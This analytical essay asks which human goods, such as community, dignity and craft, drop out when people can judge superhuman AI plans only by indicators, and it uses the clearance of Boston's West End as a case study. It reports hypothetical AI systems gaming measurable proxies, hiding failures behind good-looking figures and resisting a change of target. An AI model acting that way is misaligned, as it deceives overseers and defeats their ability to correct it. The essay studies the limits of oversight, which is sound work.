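# Which human goods would drop out when people can check AI plans only by indicators

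## Approving plans that no person can follow

Indicator-only review means approving or rejecting a plan solely on its indicators, which are quantities or yes-or-no tests that reviewers can check without understanding the plan. Household income, hospital deaths, crime rates and answers to a satisfaction survey are all indicators. Governments and companies already work partly this way. The practice matters for AI safety because an AI system much more capable than people could propose plans for an economy, a health service or a city that no person could follow, leaving reviewers with little except the indicators to go on. Some goods (things that make a human life or a society go well, whether or not anyone measures them) might then drop out of the review, meaning that they would have no effect on whether the plan passes.

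A good can survive even if the review leaves it out. A town may keep its friendships under a plan that nobody checked for its effect on friendships, by luck or because the plan happens to need them. But if the plan would destroy those friendships, the review would not prevent it. This leaves open whether neglected goods tend to be lost, though the AI researcher Paul Christiano has forecast that they will be.

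### Who proposes and who approves

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, describes in some detail how people could approve plans that AI systems write. He calls his model "open agency". Drexler was arguing against an older picture in AI safety, in which a single powerful agent holds its own goals, plans in private and acts on the result. In his model, these tasks are divided. People state a goal as a prompt. Several generative models, systems that produce text or designs on request, each draft plans, and most of the drafts are discarded. Other AI systems criticise and compare the rest. Once a plan is chosen, further systems carry it out in small steps with schedules and budgets, while independent monitors follow the results so that the plan can change. In a follow-up essay, *Role Architectures*, Drexler has people choose the plan, with AI systems to evaluate and explain the options. *Levels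 of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists five roles for users (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer), and the people in Drexler's model are approvers.

Sceptics doubt that the split makes anything safer, because a planner good enough to be worth consulting may already pose the whole problem of controlling a powerful AI. Whether or not they are right, a person still has to approve a plan they cannot follow, even if every component is honest.

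Drexler expects plans to be readable at least by the systems that carry them out, and adds in a note that people may be able to read them too, "with caveats". He calls poorly explained plans good candidates for rejection. That rule is sensible as long as the plans people can follow are nearly as good as the ones they can't. If the difference is large, the rule means giving up much better plans. For example, a council would turn down a safer and cheaper hospital system because its members couldn't follow the staffing logic, while the next city accepted it.

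A plan beyond human ability may have parts that no person understands. Drexler's later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* points out that spacecraft reach the Moon even though no single person understands everything in a space programme. This seems right, but some engineer understood each valve on the rocket, and a worried manager could ask that engineer about it.

### Why the reviewer falls back on indicators

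The essay *What Success Might Look Like* imagines a working day for Alice, who runs a company whose AI works at a level she cannot comprehend. In the morning she reads the topline metrics. Her AI assistant then spends hours walking her through interactive models of the work until they settle on some decisions for her to make. The essay compares her position to living among magic, where she doesn't need to know how the spells work, only "what they do to the environment I recognise". It also compares her to a consumer who could not build any of the products in the house but can often tell when one breaks.

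Alice gets explanations as well as indicators, but she cannot compare a simplified explanation with a plan she can't read. She can check whether the explanation is consistent and, later, whether its predictions came true. The essay concedes that a human liaison officer would never catch an AI that meant to deceive him, and leaves that job to other AIs. So the wider the gap in ability, the more her independent check depends on indicators, meaning effects she can recognise. The comparison with a consumer also makes her position look a little better than it is, because a buyer finds out within minutes that a kettle doesn't boil and can return it.

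Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* gives reasons not to rely on experienced planners to read what they can of a plan and judge whether it looks sound. Grandmasters' grades of chess programs' moves were useful only until the programs became better than the grandmasters. Chess programs can still be tested by playing each other, but medicine mostly has no such test. If an AI prescribes a drug that doctors believe is wrong for the patient, they will reject the advice and never find out if the drug would have worked better. Reviewers who trust their own sense of a good plan will likewise reject some of the best ones. A careful reviewer who knows this has a decent reason to stop reading the plans and look at the forecast results instead.

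### A proof and a city

Mathematics shows what it would take to do better. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. He made the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and it consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Software generally checks every step of a formal proof, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Nobody can read this proof in any ordinary sense. Written out, it would take about 60,000 pages (Landymore 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

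Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took one day to check, and the certificate is the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was identical to the statement in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, some from outside contributors and written in different programming languages, then verified the proof itself. None of these people had to understand the argument. The checks show that the code proves the statement but do not explain why the statement is true (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026).

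A proof checker gives complete certainty about a statement, but a person with understanding still has to say what the theorem is and vouch that the statement is the right one. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out the necessary tests eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. His first test is whether the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. He gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and zero cubed plus zero cubed equals zero cubed, so the statement as written is false. Of 290 recent OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

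For a city, nobody can write the statement. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, called the problems of social policy "wicked", as opposed to the "tame" problems that science had learned to handle. They argued that a plural society has no undisputable public good and no objective definition of equity, so a policy cannot be correct or false in the way an answer can. They also said that talk of "optimal solutions" to social problems makes no sense without severe qualifications. The difficulty they describe comes from disagreement among citizens, which a cleverer planner doesn't remove.

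Even if a city settled the matter by vote and wrote down what it wanted, the checker could not verify a claim such as "the new tram line will make the east side less lonely", because that claim does not follow from axioms. An AI could build a mathematical model of the city and prove that the plan meets the list inside the model. But the proof would be only as good as the model and the list, and both would leave out anything the voters forgot to write down.

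Even the Riemann check left out understanding, which people cared about. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof has to be something mathematicians can share, understand and learn from, and that the AI proofs are not. Someone who rejects this definition and considers the hypothesis proved can still grant that understanding played no part in the check. Mathematicians noticed this at once because they opened the file and couldn't read it, but the residents of a city may have to live under a plan for years before they notice a comparable omission.

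### Options that human concepts fit badly

The Riemann proof is hard to read mainly because of its length and format, but the mathematics it uses is familiar enough. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* considers a worse case. A superintelligent AI would probably have options that people could not have imagined, and human concepts would fit those options awkwardly at best. No human can give an example of such an option, so Conitzer writes a series of short memoirs by imaginary humans whose purpose is to serve ants, as the ants themselves would conceive of it.

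Several of the memoirs can also be read as ways of running a review. In one, humans get satisfaction from spearing anteaters near ant colonies, so they breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, drop them next to the ants and spear them. If the ants judged this plan by the number of anteaters killed, it would look very good. They have no concept of an anteater farm, and nobody could explain it to them even afterwards.

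In another memoir, the humans take only actions that ants can recognise, which means rejecting every plan the reviewers can't follow. They steer infected ants away from the nest but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. Elsewhere, the humans protect what the ants care about by name. The Ant Hill is sacred and nobody may alter it, so humans spread through the galaxy to defend it, and the ants never get to live on other planets in slightly different hills. Finally, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. Its members disagree about method, and Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants that could grasp the options would no longer be ants.

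Even if AI is never as far above people as people are above ants, a modest gap is enough to keep people from properly reviewing AI plans. Councillors who would need ten years of study to follow a plan, but must vote on it long before then, are not much better able to judge it than if they could never understand it. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will end up only somewhat ahead, so that people could still contribute usefully with a lot of effort and help. He finds that hard to believe, and thinks it more realistic that AI will be vastly superior in only some respects.

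### Six goods

The goods most likely to drop out are presumably those that are hard to operationalize, that is, to define by observations that different people could make and agree on. Six of them are examined here through real cases. Philosophers dispute the meaning of all six, so the definitions used here are working definitions.

- Community is the set of ties among people who share a place or an institution, together with their habit of relying on one another. It belongs to the group, and a family that moves away cannot take it along.
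- Dignity is a person's standing as someone whose needs and wishes count, as it shows in the way others treat them. A patient can make a full recovery after weeks of humiliation.
- Close relationships are lasting bonds between particular people who matter to each other as individuals. An equally kind stranger is no replacement.
- Craft is the skill to do a kind of work well, along with the judgement and pride that come from practising it.
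- Meaning is a person's sense that what they do matters to someone or something beyond themselves.
- Autonomy is the ability to run one's own life by one's own judgement, which takes real options and enough competence to choose among them.

These goods overlap (a craft gives many lives their meaning), and each has an obvious indicator that people treat as if it were the good itself. Reviewers can count community centres, complaints, hours of contact, output per worker, people in jobs and signed consent forms. Any of these measures can hold steady or improve while the good it stands for declines.

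### Measuring afterwards and checking beforehand

Researchers can still measure the six goods, for example by asking residents how many neighbours they would turn to for help, or asking patients whether the staff spoke to them with respect. The answers are imperfect, since people get used to their circumstances and those worst off may not reply. But researchers can often show that something has been lost if they ask before and after a change, and also ask similar people whom the change did not affect.

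A reviewer has to decide on a plan before anyone has lived under it, so nobody can survey the people it will affect, some of whom may not have been born. Today's residents can give their opinion only of a description of the plan, which omits whatever its writer did not think to mention or could not put into words. The AI could instead forecast the survey results, such as the average loneliness score in year ten, but reviewers can judge such a forecast only by how well the same method did on earlier plans of a similar kind. Originality is much of the reason for consulting a superhuman planner, and the more original a plan is, the fewer similar plans there are to check the method against.

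Drexler's small steps are the best answer to this. A city can try the plan in one district and survey the people there before deciding about the rest, which replaces some of the checking of the plan with measurement of its effects. This should work well when the damage shows up during the trial and can be reversed. It works less well when there is a long lag between damage to a good and its recognition by people who could act. A two-year trial can miss the loss of a trade's skills if they will vanish only when the present workers retire. Trials also miss losses that appear only at full scale, since people in a trial district can still rely on friends and institutions in neighboring districts.

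### What past cases can stand in for

No one has approved a superhuman plan for a city or a health service based on its indicators and then lived under it, so there is no direct evidence about which goods would drop out. The evidence has to come from analogous cases, in which people ran or approved something based on a few indicators and researchers later studied what happened to what those indicators did not measure.

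The analogies are imperfect in ways that partly offset each other. Human officials wrote the older plans, and a reviewer could have understood them with some effort, so reviewers would probably miss the same goods more easily in a plan they cannot read. On the other hand, a capable AI asked to list every good at risk might well name some that the officials of the time overlooked. A bias in the record is harder to correct for, because a case enters it only when somebody exposes the loss. Losses that nobody noticed are missing, so the lags in the known cases are probably shorter than is typical.

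Five questions make such different cases comparable:

1. What did the reviewers count? This covers the figures that actually moved the decision, which may be fewer than the figures in the file.
2. Did anyone name the good at the time? If an objector named it and lost the argument, the fault lay in the weight reviewers gave it. If nobody did, a longer list of indicators would not obviously have helped.
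3. What stood in for the good, and did that stand-in move when the good did?
4. How long did the loss take to show, and who exposed it? It matters a great deal whether the routine monitoring picked it up or an outsider had to.
5. Could anyone restore the good afterwards? If it comes back when the authorities reverse course, a mistaken approval costs some years. If it doesn't, monitoring after the fact can protect only the next place to try the plan.

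## Why a good left out of the score tends to be lost

The forecast about neglected goods comes from Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong. Christiano thought a slower failure was more realistic than the stereotyped catastrophe in which a malicious AI takes its makers by surprise. In this slower failure, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure and helps far less with the rest. His first example is persuading Bob to vote for Alice, which someone can do by trying many approaches and keeping whatever works. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because there is no feedback on which attempts helped.

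Christiano gives five pairs of goals:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty | Increasing their knowledge of the world |
| Improving reported life satisfaction | Helping people live good lives |
| Reducing reported crimes | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing effective control over resources |

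Each goal on the left usually goes along with its partner on the right, so it is tempting to use it as a stand-in. Reports of crime fall when crime falls. But police can also reduce reports by discouraging victims from making them, and such methods become more attractive the harder anyone tries to lower the number. Christiano expects AI systems to try very hard, because they can search through huge numbers of strategies. He imagines law enforcement that keeps complaints low and the public feeling safe, eventually by hiding its failures and coercing citizens.

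For a while people would catch these problems and mend the measures. Christiano thinks the mending would itself become too complicated for human reasoning, so that people would hand it over to more trial and error, aimed at some other easy target. There might never be a moment when most people agreed that things had gone wrong, since looking prosperous is one of the easy targets. In a comment under the post, he considers AI systems that act so as to produce videos people will rate as acceptable. The videos would still look fine after things had gone off the rails, and nobody could see the problem without grasping facts beyond human comprehension. This is more or less indicator-only review, with the ratings as the indicator. (He also wrote that his median expectation was for people to solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe.)

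The forecast combines two claims. The first is that AI improves fastest where it can check its results, and the record since 2019 supports this well. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The best tasks for training have answers that everyone agrees on, and a computer can check many answers within seconds, with little noise, and grade how good each one is. None of the six goods meets even the first condition, agreement. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) compares 22 domains and finds that automatic self-improvement systems have appeared where the work is easy to check. Models know law, history and economics about as well as some fields where such systems have succeeded, but those three subjects offer no target that can be checked automatically.

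Software tests are among the best indicators anyone has, so they give a rough idea of how far even a good indicator can differ from what people want. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source software to review 296 code changes written by AI. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests. Some of this is ordinary disagreement, as they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had merged.

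Christiano also claims that the goods nobody measures will decline, which does not follow from his first claim. A city's friendships will suffer as the city grows richer only if something connects them to the income figures.

### Competition for the same resources

One such connection is scarcity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a human who relies on a robot to improve the world. The world has some number L of attributes that the human values, but the human can name only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The robot receives a score, or proxy, that depends on the J named attributes and ignores the rest. The model makes four main assumptions:

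1. More of any attribute is better for the human, and more of any named attribute raises the score.
2. Every attribute uses up something. A cost function rises with each of them, and the total cost cannot exceed a fixed limit.
3. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
4. The robot keeps going until the score is as high as it can be.

Under these assumptions, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the score omits ends at its lowest possible value, even if the robot is not hostile to it. Suppose the robot has finished and some amount of an omitted attribute is left. The robot could remove a little of it without affecting the score, then use the resources this frees to increase an attribute the score includes. That would raise the score, so the robot had not finished.

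Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers score the system on revenue and engagement alone. As the system optimizes this score, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each attribute, but a system that maximizes the two scored attributes ends up with about 7 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14. The same decline follows whichever two attributes the designers score.

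A second theorem shows, roughly, that maximizing any incomplete score eventually makes the human arbitrarily badly off if two conditions hold. The first is that going far enough in any direction always leads to a world that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that some attribute left out of the score can fall low enough.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that keeping an unmeasured good uses resources that could raise the score, and this assumption often fails. A choir that rehearses in a church hall on evenings when nobody else wants the hall uses almost nothing that a plan to raise incomes would need. Some unmeasured goods even help to produce the measured ones. If nurses who trust each other make fewer mistakes, a planner trying to reduce hospital deaths has a reason to protect that trust, at least until it finds another way to prevent the mistakes. Real planners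 also stop looking for improvements at some point, whereas the robot in the model never stops and would give up the choir for a tiny gain.

How far the search for a high score goes depends partly on the reviewers. A council that accepts any plan above a modest threshold creates little pressure to sacrifice the goods it doesn't count. If AI systems draft a thousand plans and the council picks the one with the best indicators, its choice helps maximize the score, even if no drafter was trying to maximize anything.

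### A day of sixteen hours

Suppose a person has 16 hours to divide between m hours of a measured good, such as paid work, and c hours of an unmeasured one, such as time with friends. Let the true value of the day be √m + √c, so that each extra hour of either good adds less than the one before. The best split is 8 and 8, worth 5.66. If a planner maximizes only the indicator, √m, the person works all 16 hours. The indicator rises by 41%, from 2.83 to 4, while the true value falls by 29%, from 5.66 to 4.

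| Rule the planner follows | m | c | Indicator √m | True value | Loss against best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count both goods correctly | 8 | 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 | none |
| Count only m | 16 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 29% |
| Count only m, but keep at least 1 hour for c | 15 | 1 | 3.87 | 4.87 | 14% |
| Count both, with c at half its true weight | 12.8 | 3.2 | 3.58 | 5.37 | 5% |
| Count only m, but keep at least 4 hours for c | 12 | 4 | 3.46 | 5.46 | 3% |

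With 16 hours of work and none with friends, the last hour of work adds only 0.13 to the value of the day, whereas a first hour with friends would add 1. Restoring that one hour undoes about half of the damage. Accuracy matters much less after that. A floor of 4 hours with friends, half of what the person should have, brings the value back to 5.46, and so does a floor of 12 hours, which is far too high. Leaving a good out therefore loses far more value than measuring it badly, so reviewers who suspect that their list is missing a good should probably add a crude measure now instead of waiting for a better one.

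The example depends on its square roots. If the value of the day were m + c, every split would be worth 16 and the omission would do no harm. If a friendship needs six hours to exist, a floor of four doesn't help either. The more serious weakness is that the planner can meet the floor in whatever way is easiest. Four hours in a room with friends who are answering work messages would count as four hours of c. A crude floor works only as long as what reviewers count still provides the good.

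*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulates picking the best of up to 4,096 candidates by a noisy score that correlates with true quality at only 0.5. The pick achieves about half of the improvement that a perfect score would give, so a poor measure of the right thing still helps. But this depends on how the errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that when extreme errors are more common than extremely good results, picking ever higher scores becomes useless and eventually harmful, because the top scores come mostly from errors. Reviewers of a very original plan would have trouble finding out how the errors in their scores are distributed.

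### When the loss outweighs the gain

Losing a good completely can still leave people better off than before. If the person in the example starts out working two hours a day, spending one with friends and wasting the rest, the day is worth 2.41. A day with sixteen hours of work and no time with friends is worth 4.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses an example of this kind to correct Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. A world contains happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero. Its value is x + y, and its resources limit it to states where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. A planner who measures only happiness ends up with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. If the world began with 3 of each, its value falls from 6 to 4.25, but if it began with 2 of each, its value rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. The example satisfies the condition in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem, but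 maximizing the proxy does no harm from the lower starting point because beauty can't fall far enough to outweigh the gain in happiness. Neth also objects that their condition excludes any scale of value with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can fail on such scales too.

He proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible state keeps at least one of the omitted goods above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then can't lead to the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. Actual Balance, a stronger condition, holds if some omitted good is above its minimum today and every possible state with that good at its minimum is worse than today. In that case, fully maximizing the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing would.

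Reviewers can apply Actual Balance to one good at a time by asking whether any gain elsewhere could make up for having none of it. Most people would say no for close relationships, but a plan that ended a region's regular famines and also its local craft might well be worth accepting. The answer depends on how much of each good people already have, and rich cities with a lot of unmeasured good to lose are in more danger than poor ones. Neth's result concerns only the long run and gives no rate, so a plan could improve life for decades before its trades began to make it worse.

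A more capable planner sooner finds ways to raise its score by sacrificing goods the score leaves out. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen function of what its cameras see might instead rearrange the world into something nobody recognizes. They prove that under certain conditions almost any fixed score based on outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough, and that a safe score would need more information about human preferences than designers could practically supply. In their model, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and gives valuable results.

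The example of the sixteen-hour day therefore seems too reassuring. One crude floor was enough there because only one good was missing and the reader knew which one. A city has an unknown number of goods, and each floor protects only a good that somebody thought of.

### Goods that come along with something else

Many goods have never needed protection, because people got them while doing something else. Colleagues become friends because they work in the same room, and neighbours learn each other's names because they use the same shop. Such by-product goods can survive for generations without anyone listing them as goals.

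Suppose a workshop can use two methods. Under the old method, people work side by side, and a day produces 8 units of output and 4 units of friendship. Under the new one, they work alone, and a day produces 8.8 units of output and no friendship. A researcher with records from a hundred workshops, all using the old method, would find that friendship rises exactly in step with output, so output would look like an excellent indicator of friendship. If a planner then introduces the new method, output rises by 10% and friendship falls to zero.

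Nobody in the workshop had set aside time or money for friendship, so the new plan contains no cut for anyone to object to. The loss also comes all at once. When two goods compete for hours, the unmeasured one shrinks gradually and people may notice. In the workshop, every increase in output brought more friendship until the method changed, so a cautious reviewer studying the record would have become more confident in the indicator as the data grew.

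Neth points out that correlations of this kind tend to vanish under optimization. The first theorem explains why, since the best-scoring plan omits any good that is missing from the score and takes any resources to provide. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that a proxy needs testing under the kinds of choices it will guide, but notes that many proxies never become harmful. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in AI training. Early on, high scores go with real quality. Under strong optimization, the model moves towards unusual outputs that rarely appeared in the scoring system's own training, and superficial features come to largely determine the score.

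A good that arises as a by-product is safest when every workable method produces it. If every way of running a theatre needs actors who rehearse together, no plan for a theatre will get rid of the acting company. But people often believe a method must produce such a good only because they have never seen one that doesn't. Human planners mostly rearrange familiar methods, and even they have lost goods this way, as when Boston cleared its West End. A superhuman planner would find many more ways to reach the same indicator scores, and some would leave out the shop, the shared room or the colleagues.

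### Would people notice and stop?

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, the best-known reply to Christiano, begins with George Dantzig, the mathematician who invented an efficient method for linear optimization in the late 1940s. Dantzig used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer proposed. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the computer proposed 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate a common-sense diet. The reply argues that people try a new method on everything, soon notice where it fails, and stop using it there. Someone in 1950 could have worried that computers would make people forget love, honour and justice because nobody could compute them, but people did not forget them.

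Dantzig's model left out most of what makes food edible, so the computer's solution didn't account for it, as the theorem would suggest. He was safe because he could read the solution and see that 500 gallons of vinegar is not a meal. If he had been told only that the menu met every requirement in the model, he would have had no reason to reject it. The diet story therefore offers little reassurance when reviewers can't follow the plan.

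The point about love and justice holds up better, because people don't need to understand a plan to notice that they are lonely and say so. Early computers, though, mostly gave advice that people could take or leave, and those who acted on it filled in what the calculation had missed. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) connects this to the economics of contracts. No contract covers every situation, so the people carrying it out rely on norms and institutions outside the document. A removal firm knows not to drag a piano across the flowerbeds even if the contract never mentions flowers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI that can fill gaps in the same way. An AI planner that did this well would protect friendships without being asked, so goods missing from the review might survive. This is probably the strongest objection to the forecast. It holds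 even when nobody can follow the plan, but reviewers could not tell such a planner from one that optimized only the score, since both would produce good indicators.

The critic also saw no sign by the end of the 2010s that the forecast was coming true. More evidence exists now, though most of it is small in scale. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. They did not score honesty, although they instructed the models to be truthful. Harmful behaviour rose in nine of ten comparisons. The share of social media posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model and fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other. Honesty therefore declined in most cases but stayed far above its minimum, as one would expect after a short round of training. The critic's objection still holds in one respect, because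 none of this evidence shows a whole society losing a good.

The critic can still object that measurability is only one of many things that affect where AI does well. AI might also do better on problems with large datasets, or those that need little understanding of cause and effect. A country's GDP, for example, is easy to measure, but a few hundred data points are too few to train on. One answer is that better AI should overcome the other limits but would not supply a missing measure. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that substitutes for checking in fields such as creative writing still fall short of running code and seeing whether it works. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) is a little more hopeful, saying that selecting by an approximate judgement of quality raises the expected quality without guaranteeing it. The objection matters less for indicator-only review anyway, because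 reviewers would choose by what they can measure even if the AI were equally good at everything.

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, lists reasons why people who notice a loss might still keep using the AI systems that cause it. Anyone who gives up a profitable system falls behind rivals who keep it, and those who profit will lobby against restrictions. People may come to depend on the systems and lose the skills to replace them, a worry also discussed in later work on gradual disempowerment. The AI systems might themselves resist a change of target. Clarke also expects people to disagree honestly about whether anything is wrong, because defenders can cite rising figures while critics have only a vague sense that life should be better.

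Clarke's precedents are mixed. Under CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime, reported crime in New York was down 80% one year, while officers interviewed put the real fall at around 40%. The figure was badly wrong, but crime had still fallen a lot. He also thinks the pressure on academics to publish may do more good than harm, despite its effect on the quality of research.

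The formal remedies also depend on people noticing what is being lost. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot can do good if it leaves every unnamed attribute unchanged, or if the human keeps updating the score and the robot moves slowly enough for the human to react. Neth replies that both remedies require measuring the goods left out of the score, and the difficulty of measuring was the reason for using a proxy. He prefers to pursue the best proxy available and stop when life seems to be getting worse. This rule requires only a judgement about the direction of change, but the effects may come late, and a natural disaster or a recession can hide their cause. If people in a city take twenty years to realise that they no longer have friends in their neighbourhoods, the rule will not stop the plan until then.

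## Community: the clearance of Boston's West End

Boston's West End was a crowded working-class district of Italian, Jewish, Polish and Irish families, next to Massachusetts General Hospital. In 1953 the city classed it as a slum because of the state of its housing, and from 1958 it cleared 48 acres and displaced about 2,700 families. The case comes fairly close to indicator-only review, because the city relied heavily on housing scores to justify the clearance. It is also one of the few cases in which researchers interviewed residents before and after they lost their neighbourhood.

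### Penalty points for housing

The standards came from the American Public Health Association, a professional body. Its housing committee, founded in 1937, first set out what a healthy home needs: ventilation, heating, sanitation, freedom from pests and enough room (Ramsden and Smith 2017, *Remembering the West End*). It then devised a way to score real homes, which *An Appraisal Technique for Urban Problem Areas* (Twichell, Emery and Solow 1942) described while it was still being tested.

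An inspector filled in one form for each building and another for each dwelling inside it. Every defect added penalty points, so a high score meant bad housing. The physical score covered problems such as shared or outdoor toilets, missing baths and disrepair. The occupancy score covered overcrowding and a lack of services from the landlord. A third form, for the surroundings of each block, was still experimental.

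In one trial, inspectors scored a district of 849 dwellings in a Connecticut city. Twichell and colleagues then sorted 14 of its blocks into three classes, with average physical penalties of 29, 53 and 81 points. They thought the worst class needed complete demolition, while the best needed only some repairs and the removal of a few buildings. Because the best blocks lay scattered among the bad ones, they called it "unsound policy" to plan improvements there before settling the future of the whole area. They added that "even a cursory review of neighborhood characteristics" showed the area was unsuitable for housing, since it lay between a railway and the main business street. A family in a fairly sound building could therefore lose its home because of the buildings around it.

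The method was useful because it showed that Black families in the same district were paying the same rents as white families for much worse homes. The median physical penalty was 34 points for white families' homes and 67 for Black families' homes. Among homes renting for $20 to $25 a month, the medians were 24 for white families and 63 for Black families. Most cities inspected housing only when somebody complained, and complaints would probably not have revealed this difference.

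Officials also valued the scores because they were easy to understand. Around 1951 Herbert Rogers, a federal sanitary engineer who helped train cities in the method, described it as a way to evaluate "a very complex problem" so that laymen could grasp the essentials and plan action. Reviewers of an AI's plan would want indicators for a similar reason.

The method, as Twichell and colleagues describe it, includes nothing about friends, relatives nearby or help between neighbours. The inspectors were already asking households about their rent, income and rats, so they could easily have asked about these too. Housing reformers of the time did care about community, and from the early 1930s they had wanted to build "neighborhood units", each with its own school, church and playground, where they expected community life to develop. But they tended to assume that slums had no community life. The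 Chicago sociologists Robert Faris and Warren Dunham had mapped hospital admissions and found many mental disorders concentrated in run-down central districts, which they described as chaotic. Critics replied that people who fell ill might have moved into those districts afterwards. If bad housing and a broken community went together, a housing score could serve as a measure of both, and clearance would fix them together.

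The link between housing and infectious disease was well established by then, but the link with mental health was not. In 1953, the year Boston designated the West End, the sociologist Stuart Chapin wrote to the head of the committee that the mental side was "a much less tangible and more difficult problem".

### What the city cleared

The Boston Housing Authority announced its plan for the West End in 1953. Appraisals had found about 63% of the dwellings substandard, according to Boyles's *The demolition of the West End*. The West End Museum's *Population and Housing Trends in the Post-Renewal West End* describes a 1950 planning report that put the share at 80% and promised to rehouse everyone from substandard homes at prices they could afford. The 1950 report also called the district overcrowded, though it noted on the same page that the population had been falling for decades. By either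 figure, at least a fifth of the homes met the standard, but the city decided to level the whole neighbourhood.

Residents began receiving eviction letters in 1958. The Boston Redevelopment Authority, which had taken over the project, assured them that displaced families would have first preference for the new homes. Fifteen years after demolition began, the only new residential buildings were six luxury towers, which few of those families could have afforded. The neighbourhood had about 12,000 residents before the announcement and about 2,000 in 1970.

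The project worked by the planners' own measures, since the museum agrees that overcrowding fell and housing quality rose. But the planners had applied these measures to an area of land, and most of the people living there were now new. Replacing poor tenants with rich ones will improve any district's housing figures, whatever happens to the tenants who leave.

### Interviews before and after

Erich Lindemann, the head of psychiatry at Massachusetts General Hospital, was known for his work on grief. After a fire at a Boston nightclub in 1942, he found that survivors' recovery from their burns depended partly on how well they grieved, which depended on the people around them. He later studied emotional crises in Wellesley, a comfortable suburb, but those crises affected individual households at different times and for different reasons. He wanted to see how a single crisis affected a whole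 community, and the city was about to cause one by clearing the West End, next door to his hospital.

Lindemann founded a research centre with federal money in 1956, and the psychologist Marc Fried became its research director. The team surveyed West Enders before and after the move, and interviewed married couples together and residents in groups. After the move, it asked people whether they had felt sad or depressed, how long the feeling lasted and how they felt when the buildings came down, according to the West End Museum's *Marc Fried and the Human Cost of Urban Renewal*.

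Herbert Gans, a sociologist on the project, lived in the West End from October 1957 to May 1958. He agreed that the area was crowded and some buildings were dilapidated, but concluded that it "was not really a slum", as the museum's *Herbert Gans* quotes him, and that many residents' problems came from elsewhere. He called it a peer group society, in which people were more committed to the group they had grown up with than to any one friend.

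Fried published the results on grief in 1963, in the chapter *Grieving for a Lost Home*. Hawkins (1971) quotes the main figures in *Knowledge of the Social and Emotional Implications of Urban Renewal*. Of 250 women, 26% still felt sad or depressed two years after the move, and another 20% had felt that way for six months to two years. Fried therefore counted 46% of the women as having a fairly severe grief reaction or worse. The share among 317 men was 38%.

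These numbers would be hard to interpret by themselves, because some people in any neighbourhood will report a long spell of sadness over two years, and Fried's percentages come without a comparison group of people who kept their homes. Fried's other result is more convincing. The team had asked residents before the move how they liked living in the West End, and the answers predicted who would grieve:

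| Women's view of the West End before the move | Share with severe grief afterwards |
|---|---|
| Liked living there very much | 73% |
| Positive, but less strongly | 53% |
| Ambivalent or negative | 34% |

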